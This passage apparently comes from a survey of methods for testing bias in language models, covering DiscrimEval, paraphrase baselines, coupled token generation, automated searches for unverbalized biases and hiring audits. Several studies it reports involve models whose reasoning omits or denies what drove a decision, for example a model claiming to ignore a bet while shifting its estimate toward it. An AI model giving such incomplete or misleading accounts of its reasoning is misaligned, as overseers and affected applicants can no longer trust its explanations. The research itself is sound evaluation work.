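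DiscrimEval, a test of high-stakes decisions, had produced some of the clearest evidence of bias. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) used 70 yes-or-no questions, written with a language model's help, such as whether to make someone a job offer or grant them a visa. "Yes" was always good for the person. The researchers varied the person's age, race and gender, which gave 9,450 prompts, and measured how far the log-odds of "yes" differed from those for a 60-year-old White man. Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model, favored women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and disfavored people over 60.

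Tamkin and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by rewriting the questions in six other ways, including as a formal list, in emotional language and with typing errors. The size of the bias varied, but its direction stayed the same. Researchers in causal inference recommend checking for this kind of stability across versions. Telling the model that using protected characteristics was illegal, and to imagine a profile without them, reduced the average score to about 0.15, while its decisions remained highly correlated with the originals. This would be surprising if the model had been reacting only to incidental wording.

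Yang and colleagues ran the explicit version of DiscrimEval on Llama 3.1. They compared the 60-year-old White man with 14 profiles that each changed one attribute. The effects were large before they applied the paraphrase baseline. On the 70B model, making the person Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to turn an even chance into 73 percent. But none of the 14 contrasts was significant when compared with paraphrases. They note that this does not contradict the original result, because they tested a different model.

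Another reason for caution is that all of Yang and colleagues' DiscrimEval tests ignored direction. They tested whether changing the person's race alters the answer more than rewording does, but the original finding was that changing race alters the answer in one direction. They had the log-odds for the original, the swapped version and the paraphrase, so they could also have compared the average shifts. On the 70B model, all four racial contrasts raised the log-odds, by 0.69 to 1.00. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since all four contrasts use the same prompts about a White man for comparison, but a signed test would still have been informative.

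They did use a signed test on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019. They selected 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, balanced by gender, and asked two sizes of Qwen3 which profession each person had. Changing the subject of a biography from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor", and the reverse change raised them by about as much. The estimated effect was 0.52 for the 8B model and 0.49 for the 32B model, and both are extremely unlikely to be due to chance.

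The calculation shows why a signed test can separate gender from wording. For each biography i, let Δ be the log-odds for the gender-swapped version minus the log-odds for the paraphrase, and let d be +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. Yang and colleagues fit

$$\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where ε is random error. With equal numbers of men and women, the estimate of β is half the difference between the average Δ for swaps to female and the average Δ for swaps to male. Suppose swaps to female change the log-odds by −0.7 and swaps to male change them by +0.3. Then β is (−0.7 − 0.3) / 2 = −0.5. The remaining −0.2, which is common to both kinds of swap, cancels out. An effect of editing that does not depend on gender would cancel in the same way.

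The shift rarely changed an answer. The gender swap raised the flip rate by only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more than the paraphrase did, because the models already assigned probabilities near 0 or 1 for most biographies. Typical log-odds were many units from zero, and moving them from 15 to 14.5 makes no practical difference. The same half-unit shift would matter more in closer cases, where it would lower a probability of 50 percent to 38 percent.

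### What a null result leaves open

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that any rewording of a medical case may change its meaning. Changing "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense" arguably makes the pain sound a little worse, and a doctor might reasonably take that into account. If some paraphrases change the right answer, the baseline includes justified changes, and a real effect of gender has to be larger to exceed it.

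A null result is also weak evidence of no effect if the test is too small. The MedPerturb tests used 100 cases and the DiscrimEval tests 70 questions. The Bias in Bios results show how the number of texts can affect the outcome. The gender swap significantly raised the 8B model's flip rate on the 4,472 biographies. On a separate set of 1,724, the increase was no longer significant (p = 0.093), although the signed test still found a shift of about half a log-odds unit. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret their null results as a failure to distinguish a swap from a paraphrase, not necessarily as the absence of an effect.

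They also ran simulations to see which measures are most likely to detect an effect. Jensen-Shannon divergence and its relative did far better than the flip rate and mutual information, because they register changes in probability that do not alter the answer. But the simulated effects were random numbers averaging zero, which pushed some answers up and others down. The simulations therefore showed how well each measure detects added scatter, whereas bias against a group is more likely to push answers in one direction.

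Unsigned measures can easily miss such a small push. Suppose rewording moves the log-odds of each application up or down at random, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Changing the name does the same but also adds 0.2 every time. Over 1,000 pairs, the average shift when the name changes is 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.03, so a signed test would almost certainly detect it.

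For small shifts, Jensen-Shannon divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in log-odds. The average squared shift is 1.04 when the name is changed and 1.00 when the prompt is reworded. The standard error of that difference is about 0.06, so a test of squared shifts would usually fail to detect it.

The paraphrase baseline is still useful for signed measures, provided that the tester uses the same measure for both changes. Testers should compare the average shift after a name change with the average shift after a paraphrase, and flip rates with flip rates. Even if paraphrases flip as many answers as name changes do, the model may still consistently favor one group.

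### Removing the effect of chance

Models also give different answers to the same prompt. Yang and colleagues collected ten answers to each MedPerturb prompt and checked whether editing the prompt changed the answers more than repeating it did. The edit had a larger effect than chance in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model they tested, including the gender swap on two of the three questions for the 70B model. But 12 of those 14 effects were not significant when compared with the effects of paraphrasing. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole drop.

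Researchers can read the model's probabilities directly instead of collecting repeated answers. Poulain and colleagues did this for the pain cases by recording the probability of "no". This works well for one-word answers, but some companies do not reveal the probabilities, and the probability of a single token is of little use for assessing a long written response.

Coupled generation is another option for anyone who can control how the model selects its words. A common procedure can be written as follows. For each candidate token k, the program takes the logarithm of its probability p, adds a random number u, and selects the token with the highest total:

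$$t = \arg\max_k \left(\log p_k + u_k\right)$$

If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it. A tester can reuse the same numbers for the second version of a text, so that different random draws don't cause a difference between the outputs.

Suppose a model accepts an application with probability 0.50 under one name and 0.52 under another. If each answer is sampled with separate random numbers, the two answers differ in 50 percent of pairs, which is also how often the answers to two identical applications would differ. If both answers are sampled with the same random numbers, they differ in only 2 percent of pairs, always in favor of the second name. The expected difference in acceptance is 2 percentage points with both methods, but separate random numbers require about 25 times as many pairs to estimate it with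 the same precision.

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, derive the general relationship. If R and R′ are the two scores, the variance of their difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{separate}} = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}} + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, R')$$

where the covariance is that under shared random numbers. Sharing helps whenever the covariance is positive, meaning that the same random numbers tend to produce high scores in both cases. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared different models on the same questions, and needed up to 75 percent fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. The algebra is the same for one model given two versions of a text.

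Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, used shared randomness to look for bias. They had Llama 3 8B invent census records for 114 people, then changed each person's sex and had the model rewrite the rest of the record using the original random numbers. Men and women had the same median income in the original records, so comparing the medians showed no difference. But when sex was changed, income stayed the same or fell for most of the men and stayed the same or rose for most of the women.

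The researchers could also separate two effects, because each record listed sex before occupation and occupation before income. They could let occupation change along with sex, or keep it fixed and regenerate only what followed. Income tended to move in the same direction in both cases, though it varied more when the other details could change. The first approach is closer to Kusner and colleagues' definition, and the second is closer to editing one word of a finished application.

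Coupled generation does not remove sensitivity to wording. Chatzi and colleagues had the model write a story about a sea captain called Lyra, who finds treasure but ends up alone. When they changed her name to Maeve and kept the same random numbers, the story began almost identically, but the captain was reunited with her lost love. Changing the ship's name or removing the word "trusty" also altered the story, so a tester who uses shared random numbers still needs paraphrases.

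Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, extend the idea to finished texts whose random numbers nobody saved. They infer random numbers that could have produced the text and regenerate it with a modified model. They also point out that the result depends on the assumed selection procedure, because different procedures can give every token the same probability and still produce different tokens in the counterfactual case. The flip rate under shared randomness therefore depends partly on the procedure, while the expected difference in acceptance does not.

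### Changing the texts that the test starts from

Even a precise measurement applies only to the kind of text tested. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues examined what happens when a tester slightly alters the original sentences before making the swap. They used a language model to replace up to three words in each sentence with others that fit the context. The new sentence didn't have to keep the original meaning, because they compared it only with its own swapped version.

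Zhang and colleagues tried this on a classifier that judged whether film reviews were favorable. For gender, they kept only the sentences in which swapping a gendered word changed the classifier's probability by less than 0.005. Only two of these sentences contained the word "actor", and changing it to "actress" made the average rating slightly less favorable. They then generated 141,780 variations of the two sentences, and in those the same change made the average rating more favorable. Most other pairs of gendered words also showed a bias toward the female term that the original sentences had not revealed.

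The results for synonyms were similar. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers with existing methods designed to keep the verdict the same when a synonym replaced a word, such as "movie" for "film". For about 96 percent of the test sentences, they found a similar sentence, usually with only one or two words changed, in which a synonym reversed the verdict of two of these classifiers. But some of the reversals may have been justified, because human judges gave the same verdict before and after the synonym swap for 85 percent of the original sentences but only 71 percent of the altered ones.

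The 141,780 variations are also less informative than their number suggests, because they all come from two sentences and share most of their words. They show that the original estimate was unreliable, but a few hundred unrelated reviews would tell a tester more about how the classifier treats actors and actresses in general.

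## Searching for dependencies nobody has listed in advance

A test that only swaps names won't reveal whether the model also marks people down for casual writing. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about research on models that grade other models' answers, which mostly checks for known faults such as a preference for long answers. Some researchers now have one language model suggest what to vary in a test of another.

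Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed an early version in *Walk the Talk?*. They had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and edit them one at a time, then compared each concept's effect with how often the tested model's explanations mentioned it. In an introductory example, they asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74 percent of the time, and still chose the woman 70 percent of the time after the candidates' genders were swapped, but its explanations never mentioned gender.

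The method also found a pattern that earlier work on the same questions had not reported. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were asked whether a rich or a low-income volunteer was "generally incompetent", they almost always declined to choose and explained that the question was ambiguous. When the references to wealth were removed, both models often picked the man who had asked for help, even though the question was just as ambiguous. The mention of a social group had apparently made them cautious. However, Matton and colleagues used only 30 questions from each dataset.

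### From 30 applications to three findings

Arcuschin and colleagues turned the idea into an automatic search across thousands of texts. Their loan task, for example, uses 2,500 invented applications.

A program sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity and picks three from each. OpenAI's o3 receives these 30 applications, without the tested model's answers, and proposes concepts that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's religion or tone. For each concept, o3 writes one instruction for adding it to a text and another for removing it or replacing it with its opposite.

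GPT-4.1-mini follows the instructions to write two versions of each application. GPT-5.2 then rates up to 100 pairs per concept on a five-point scale, and the concept is kept if at least three quarters of them score 4 or 5. For loans, o3 proposed 256 concepts. Removing 65 duplicates and 39 concepts with poor pairs left 152.

Next, the tested model judges original applications and writes out its reasoning. A concept is removed if the model cites it as a reason in more than 30 percent of its responses, because the aim is to find influences the model doesn't disclose. For Claude Sonnet 4, this removed 68 concepts and left 84.

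The model then judges the edited pairs, starting with 200 and adding more in each round. At the usual 5 percent significance level, 84 tests would produce about four false alarms by chance, so the researchers divide 0.05 by 84 and require a p-value below about 0.0006. Checking the results after every round makes false alarms more likely, so the early thresholds are stricter still. Halfway through the applications, the p-value has to be about one in a million or lower. The researchers also drop a concept if simulations show it has less than a 1 percent chance of reaching significance. Stopping early saved about a third of the cost, which came to roughly $5,000 for all models and tasks.

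A concept that survives is called an unverbalized bias. Let D⁺ be the set of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with more of the concept, and D⁻ the set in which it accepts only the version with less. An unverbalized bias has to meet two conditions. The sizes of D⁺ and D⁻ must differ significantly on McNemar's test, and the model must rarely cite the concept when its decision changes:

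$$\frac{1}{|D^+ \cup D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^+ \cup D^-} V(x) \le \tau$$

V(x) is 1 if the reasoning for either version cites the concept as a justification, and 0 otherwise. The threshold τ is 0.3. Of Claude's 84 concepts, 59 failed the second condition and 22 never reached significance. The remaining three were about race, ethnicity and religion.

### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models released in 2025 on loans, university admissions and hiring for a software job. They reported 52 effects of 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. The table gives the number of models with each effect and its size in points. "None" means that no model had an unverbalized effect, though a model may have cited the concept openly.

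| Version favored | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 5 models, 2.8 to 5.1 | 5 models, 1.5 to 2.8 | 3 models, 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | 5 models, 2.7 to 5.1 | 2 models, 2.0 to 6.0 | 4 models, 2.6 to 5.8 |
| Minority religion | None | 1 model, 3.7 | None |
| Spanish speaker | 1 model, 4.0 | None | None |
| Formal writing | None | 2 models, 3.3 to 4.4 | None |
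| Better English | None | 3 models, 2.1 to 4.8 | None |

Every gender effect favored women, and every racial or ethnic effect favored the minority. The researchers suggest that training against discrimination may have overshot, but they have no direct evidence for this.

The largest loan effect was Claude Sonnet 4's 6.0-point preference for minority applicants, measured across 1,490 pairs. The reported p-value implies that roughly 150 decisions changed, about 120 in favor of the minority applicant and 30 against. In one pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude flagged possible fraud when the application called him Caucasian, but described the income as strong when it called him African American. Claude's 3.7-point preference for minority religions was also mostly unstated, as Claude cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where its decision changed.

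Some of the published confidence intervals make the evidence look weaker than it is. All 52 effects passed the strict significance test, yet 17 of the intervals include zero. The interval method treats the original and edited applications as unrelated samples, so it loses the precision gained by comparing each application with its own edited copy.

The count of 52 is inflated because o3 often proposed the same concept in several forms. Claude's six results in hiring are four versions of gender and two of race. GPT-4.1 has two results with opposite titles, "Favors Male" with an effect of −2.8 points and "Favors Female" with an effect of +2.9, and both mean that women did better. The form of a concept can also determine whether a result appears. Claude had significant effects for three concepts about favoring men, but a fourth with nearly the same title was excluded because Claude cited gender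 too often.

### Effects that the editing might explain

Some of the edits changed more than the concept being tested. One loan application paired the name Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, an unusual combination that might affect the decision. Some edits signaled race by adding membership in Alpha Phi Alpha, a historically Black fraternity, to a résumé. Bertrand and Mullainathan had rejected this method for their own audit.

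The quality check caught many problems of this kind. For example, it rejected a test of age because the "older" résumés also had longer careers. But it missed others, including one in a pair of requests meant to differ only in tone. The casual applicant wanted a vacation to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal one called the vacation "much-needed" and wanted to take the family along. Gemma 3 27B approved only the formal version, perhaps partly because it gave a better reason for the request.

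Arcuschin and colleagues did not use a paraphrase baseline. Random sensitivity to wording should not produce a significant result on McNemar's test, but a consistent side effect of the rewriting could. For example, the rewriting model might also polish whichever version is supposed to have more of the concept.

The overlapping gender concepts help rule out polishing as the explanation. "Favors Male" and "Favors Female" use the same two kinds of text but reverse which one should have more of the concept. Polishing would have made men do better in one test and women in the other, but women did better in both. The racial concepts show the same pattern in several models. This doesn't rule out a habit of describing women or minorities more favorably, but the researchers examined the gender and race edits in hiring and found that they changed only names, pronouns and other identity markers.

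There is no such reversed test for Spanish fluency, and the evidence of bias is weaker. To see how much the results depended on the rewriting, Arcuschin and colleagues generated the résumé edits three times and gave them to Gemma 3 12B. Adding Spanish raised acceptance by 0.7 to 2.6 points. Adding a willingness to relocate raised it by 2.2 to 3.1 points, and adding skill with equipment raised it by 1.9 to 2.8. Neither of these two had counted as a bias in the main search. An employer may reasonably value all three, so the additions are not neutral paraphrases. But the comparison suggests that other favorable additions help a résumé about as much as Spanish does.

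The researchers also tested whether the preference for Spanish reflected a preference for language skills in general or an association with Hispanic people. They added fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 résumés and tested four models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French and German changed it by between −2.5 and +2.0. Mandarin raised it by 5.5 points in one model and by 0 to 2.5 in the others. The researchers read this as a sign of an ethnic or cultural component. However, none of the effects remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, in which the researchers had originally found the preference for Spanish.

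The effect of formal writing did not carry over to hiring, where it was −1.3 points and not significant. Better English raised acceptance in hiring by 21.5 points, far more than any effect in the table, but the search left it out of the results because the model cited it in 79 percent of its responses.

### What a missing explanation means

When a bias is unverbalized, someone reading the model's reasoning would usually not learn that the concept mattered. The reasoning may still be true, and the model may not be concealing anything.

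In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) distinguish unfaithful reasoning, which misrepresents how the model reached its answer, from incomplete reasoning, which omits part of it. They gave small models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning omitted the hint at least 80 percent of the time. But when they sampled 16 responses to the same question from one model, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90 percent. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or metadata.

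They also found that a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned in it. Religion may have affected the loan decisions in the same way. In the pair of applications that differed only in religion, Claude assessed the same debt in opposite ways and reached opposite decisions. Religion may have influenced which assessment Claude wrote, and that assessment could then have led to the decision. A loan officer who read only one response would still see just a plausible argument about debt.

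Another problem is that the formal definition counts a concept as cited even when the model dismisses it as "not a factor". Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, sometimes wrote that an applicant's background was "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background did affect the decision, that statement is more misleading than not mentioning the background, yet it helps to keep the concept off the list.

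In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) avoid this by sorting reasoning into four groups, according to whether it admits a bias, mentions a possible one, doesn't mention one or denies it. They asked newer models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them about a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on a certain side of a threshold. In one case, the estimate had to be 40 million or less for the good cause to receive the money. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate down to 36 million, while insisting that it was ignoring the bet. Its reasoning mentions the bet repeatedly, so a test that only checks whether the bet is mentioned would miss the problem.

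Grok's results also show that a model may still be biased when the search finds nothing. The search found no unverbalized biases in Grok's admissions decisions, but Grok discussed whether applicants belonged to a racial minority in 67.5 percent of its responses to the original applications, and wrote of one name that it "adds diversity value". The search dropped that concept before testing it, so it never measured how much race affected Grok's decisions. GPT-4.1 mentioned the same concept in 6 percent of responses and favored minority applicants by 2.6 points.

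The model that checks the reasoning also makes mistakes. GPT-5-mini agreed with human judges on 84 of 100 responses, and when they disagreed, it was usually because GPT-5-mini reported a citation that the judges did not find. Arcuschin and colleagues also planted biases in Gemma 3 27B by instructing it to favor certain applicants. The search found 34 of the 40 biases that the model was told to hide, and correctly excluded all 40 that it was told to state. But the instructions for the hidden biases told the model to "always" approve or reject on the basis of the concept. Such a bias should be much easier to detect than a shift of three points.

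Training a model to reason at length did not make it noticeably more open about its biases. On the loan task, QwQ-32B and a standard model built on the same base each had three unverbalized biases, and the search excluded about 97 percent of the significant concepts for both because the models had cited them. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured bias in reasoning and in answers separately and found that the correlation between the two was mostly below 0.6 across five models.

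### Better ways to propose concepts

The search can find only the dependencies that o3 proposes after reading 30 texts. The instructions also direct o3 to pay special attention to things that should not matter, "e.g., protected attributes", which pointed it toward gender and race even though nobody had to list them. Karvonen and Marks had already found both biases by hand on the same résumés. Finding them again confirms that the search works, but does not show that it can find biases nobody expected.

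A language model can propose stranger features if it sees how the tested model behaves. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) show a language model a set of answers and the scores that a reward model gave them. The language model proposes features that might raise the score, and after each round of tests it suggests variations on the most promising ones. One answer contained a typing error, so the language model proposed spelling mistakes, which lowered the score by 0.40. Repeated words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spaces between words raised it by 0.91. A person would probably not have listed the final version, three spaces between words, but it still raised the score in later tests on new questions. Wang and colleagues used three models to make the edits for these later tests, so that one model's habits would be less likely to explain the result.

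Lai and colleagues begin with seven known biases and ask the tested model to explain its mistakes, then have another model look for new biases in the explanations. They keep a proposed bias if it raises the error rate at all, without testing for significance. They listed the most biases, 48, for a small model that was wrong 48.6 percent of the time before they changed anything, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Some of those 48 are probably noise. The more concepts a search produces, the more it needs a strict test like the one Arcuschin and colleagues used, but a stricter test makes small effects harder to find. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that with 1,600 pairs and a threshold of 0.001, an effect has to be about 4.6 points to have an 80 percent chance of detection if a fifth of the decisions change.

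## What the tests have found in hiring and other decisions

Most of the largest counterfactual tests of chat models in hiring found that the models favor women. Their results on race differ, and a study of a different kind of model found an advantage for men and for White applicants. Differences in study design explain part of the disagreement.

### Four hiring audits

*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) summarizes how An, Huang and colleagues adapted the résumé audit to language models and what they found. They invented about 361,000 résumés, assigned work experience, education and skills at random, and added names that suggest a gender and a race. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the résumés from 0 to 100. All five gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men.

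The gaps were small. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored Black women 0.38 points higher than White men, White women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of applicants would pass. The gaps would then raise a Black woman's chance of passing by 1.7 percentage points and lower a Black man's by 1.4.

A test of race alone would have missed most of these differences. With equal numbers in each group, Black applicants would score only 0.07 points below White applicants on average, because the advantage for Black women offsets the penalty for Black men.

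In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose between two applicants, giving each model a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again in a fresh session. Over about 30,000 decisions in 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time, and every model favored women by a statistically significant margin.

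The order of the CVs had a larger effect. The models chose the first CV 63.5 percent of the time. Each pair was tested in both orders, so the two figures together imply that the models chose the woman about 70 percent of the time when she came first and 43 percent when she came second. An auditor who always listed the man first would have concluded that the models favor men.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. They stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status in a block of text near the top of the résumé, and made eight versions of every résumé to cover all the combinations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates, who also differed in their qualifications. To separate these influences, the researchers fit

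$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{g} \beta_g D_g + \gamma \cdot Q + \lambda F$$

Here p is the probability that the model chooses candidate i over candidate j, and D is the difference between them in one demographic attribute g. Q holds the differences in their qualifications, F is the difference in their position in the prompt, and γ and λ are the weights on Q and F. Each β is a group's advantage in log-odds when everything else is equal.

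Twenty of the models had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For these, β was 0.119 for women, 0.079 for Black candidates and −0.066 for disabled candidates. A value of 0.119 means the model would choose the woman about 53 times out of 100 if the candidates were otherwise identical. An extra year of education has about the same effect. Rozado's result is 0.28 on the same scale.

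Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, found the opposite pattern in embedding models. These models convert text into lists of numbers, which lets a search program find the documents most similar to a query. Wilson and Caliskan put 80 names on about 550 résumés, compared them with job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the most similar 10 percent for each job. They ran a significance test for each occupation on each of three models. White names did better in 85.1 percent of the tests and Black names in 8.6 percent. Men's names did better in 51.9 percent and women's in 11.1 percent. Black men's names never did better than White men's.

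These percentages are shares of tests, not applicants. White names had an advantage in nearly all the tests, but even a very small advantage could produce the same percentages if it was consistent enough.

### Why the audits disagree

The four audits differ in several respects at once, which makes it hard to attribute the disagreement to any one of them.

| | Models | How the group appears | Task | Who did better |
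|---|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | 5 chat models | Name | Score each résumé | Women, and White men over Black men |
| Rozado | 22 chat models | Name | Choose one of two | Women |
| Wang, Shen and Thaler | 20 with post-training, 9 without | Stated outright | Choose one of two | Women, Black candidates, non-disabled candidates |
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | Name | Rank by similarity to the job | Men, White candidates |

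The type of model is an obvious possible explanation. An embedding model isn't instructed to be fair and can't reason about such an instruction. It only measures how close two texts are, and the name is part of the text. Wilson and Caliskan also chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the US population, so the models may have favored common names rather than White ones. Name frequency can't explain the advantage for men, because the researchers chose men's and women's names that were about equally common within each race.

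Models can favor one name over another when both suggest the same group. In *Fragile preferences*, Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons. In an audit with only a few names per group, such a preference could look like racial or gender bias.

Post-training clearly affects bias in chat models. Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten post-trained models with versions of the same architecture that had no post-training. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 0.101, or 396 percent, and the advantage for Black candidates by 0.077, or 413 percent. It also increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 0.053, or 152 percent.

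The percentages are less dramatic than they look, because before post-training the models gave qualifications almost no weight and chose nearly at random. Post-training increased the weight on every qualification by 235 to 352 percent, making the models more decisive overall. Relative to the weight on qualifications, the advantage for women grew by roughly 10 to 50 percent, and the penalty for disability shrank. But the absolute effect matters more to an applicant, and it grew for all three groups.

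Wang, Shen and Thaler searched Olmo 3's published training data for the source of the difference between groups. Safety examples that advocated a group's equal standing were 34 percent less common for disability than for gender, and 40 percent less common than for race. This fits the results, but the researchers did not test whether retraining a model on more balanced data would remove the penalty.

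The chat models already leaned slightly toward women and Black candidates before post-training, so a lack of post-training does not by itself explain why embedding models favored White men.

Choosing between candidates also produces a larger gap than scoring them. Rozado had the same 22 models rate the same CVs one at a time, from 1 to 10. Women's average was negligibly higher, and no individual model showed a significant gap. A model can give two similar candidates an 8, but when it has to choose one, even a slight preference for a name may decide which. Choice tests are therefore a poor guide to bias at a firm that scores everyone separately, and scoring tests may miss a bias that affects the choice between two finalists.

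Comparing published effect sizes can mislead too. Many audits report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within each group. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found values above 2, which researchers normally consider enormous, but noted that some of the models gave nearly identical ratings every time. If a model always scores one group between 79 and 81 and the other between 82 and 84, d is very large even though the averages differ by only about 3 points out of 100.

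How an audit signals the group seems to matter less for gender. When Rozado added a line stating each candidate's gender, the share of women chosen rose only from 56.9 to 58.9 percent. Replacing the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and giving each label to men and women equally often removed the gap.

The evidence on race is harder to reconcile. An and colleagues signaled race with names and found a penalty for Black men, while Wang, Shen and Thaler stated race outright and found an advantage for Black candidates that did not depend significantly on gender. The use of names probably does not explain the difference by itself, because models rated people of color above White men in another experiment, described by Knowledge at Wharton, that changed only names and pronouns. Wang, Shen and Thaler's 2026 study also used newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Separating the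 effect of the signal from that of the model would require testing both signals on the same models.

The date of the model can't explain every conflicting result either. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two résumé studies of the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias. The other found neither, but did find discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation.

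Wang, Shen and Thaler also compared the models with employers. In a review of earlier audits, Black applicants received 32 percent fewer positive responses than equally qualified White applicants, whereas the models chose Black candidates 9 percent more often. Disabled applicants received 41 percent fewer positive responses from employers, and the models chose them 6 percent less often. The sizes of these gaps are not directly comparable, because an employer can call back both applicants or neither, as most did in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, while the models had to choose exactly one.

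### Opposite gaps that average to zero

All four audits give a model an existing résumé. *Automating inequality?*, which appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in November 2026, also studies résumés written by models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations and assigned the applicant's gender at random in the prompt. They then examined the scores and salaries that models recommended.

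Across all occupations, the average gap in screening scores between women and men was close to zero. But women scored lower than men in some occupations that mostly employ men, and higher in some that mostly employ women. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI who commented on the paper in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), says a woman's chance of passing the first screening was 4.8 percentage points lower in occupations where women hold fewer than 10 percent of the jobs. He puts the gap in scores in the most segregated occupations at about 2.7 percent.

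Carrasco Farré concludes that auditors should examine each occupation separately, because a model can look fair on average without being fair in any occupation. With 98 occupations, though, a few gaps will look significant by chance, so a consistent relationship between the gap and the share of women in an occupation is more convincing than a list of the largest gaps.

The average also depends on which occupations a study includes. The same models would appear biased against women if the sample had more male-dominated jobs. An early summary of the project by Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, did report discrimination against women, especially in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations.

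*Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation* found part of the same pattern in 2026 with more than 14,000 invented Mexican CVs. For traditionally masculine roles, women's CVs scored higher when only the name and stated gender were changed to a man's.

Rozado also found that the models chose the woman more often in professions that employed more women, with a correlation of 0.48. But women came out ahead in all 70 professions, although the lead was not significant for carpenters. An and colleagues likewise found an advantage for women in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. Occupational stereotypes may therefore influence models that favor women overall, and whether women end up behind in a given job depends on how strong each tendency is.

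In *Automating inequality?*, a model wrote a different résumé for each applicant, so the résumés were not strict counterfactual pairs. After the researchers removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the intended gender 81 percent of the time. The study's design distinguishes bias in the writing from bias in the later screening. Supplying specific details about education and experience reduced some of the differences in writing but did not remove every gap in the assessments.

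Telling the models to be neutral had little effect, but Carrasco Farré reports that telling them to favor women changed scores by more than 20 percent, far more than the original gap. The results varied by model and by whether a name or an explicit statement conveyed gender, so they don't show how any particular employer's software behaves.

### Advice that changes with the user's name

Models may treat the same group differently when they advise people than when they judge them. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) tested what salaries models would tell otherwise equivalent men and women to seek. In the first study, which stated the person's gender, the recommendations were $2,408 higher for men on average. In the second, where only the name indicated gender, they were $5,820 higher for men across four models and 80,000 queries.

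The second average, $5,820, combines four models whose gaps differed widely. The gap was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for a Claude model. Each model answered 20,000 queries, so the three models other than Claude must have had an average gap of about $2,500. All four favored men, so the direction of the gap is well supported, but $5,820 is not a good estimate for a typical model.

Tests of hiring decisions and tests of pay advice measure different behavior, so a model that favors women in hiring may still give them worse advice about pay.

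Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI studied a much wider range of requests in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024). They changed only the user's name and had a language model look for stereotypes in the differences between the responses. For example, ChatGPT might interpret "ECE" in a request for projects as early childhood education if the user had a woman's name and as electrical and computer engineering if the user had a man's name. They found that fewer than 1 percent of the differences associated with names reflected a harmful stereotype.

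That result concerns recognizable stereotypes in ordinary conversations. Someone comparing two salary recommendations could easily miss a $2,500 gap, because neither answer looks prejudiced.

### Politicians, countries and companies

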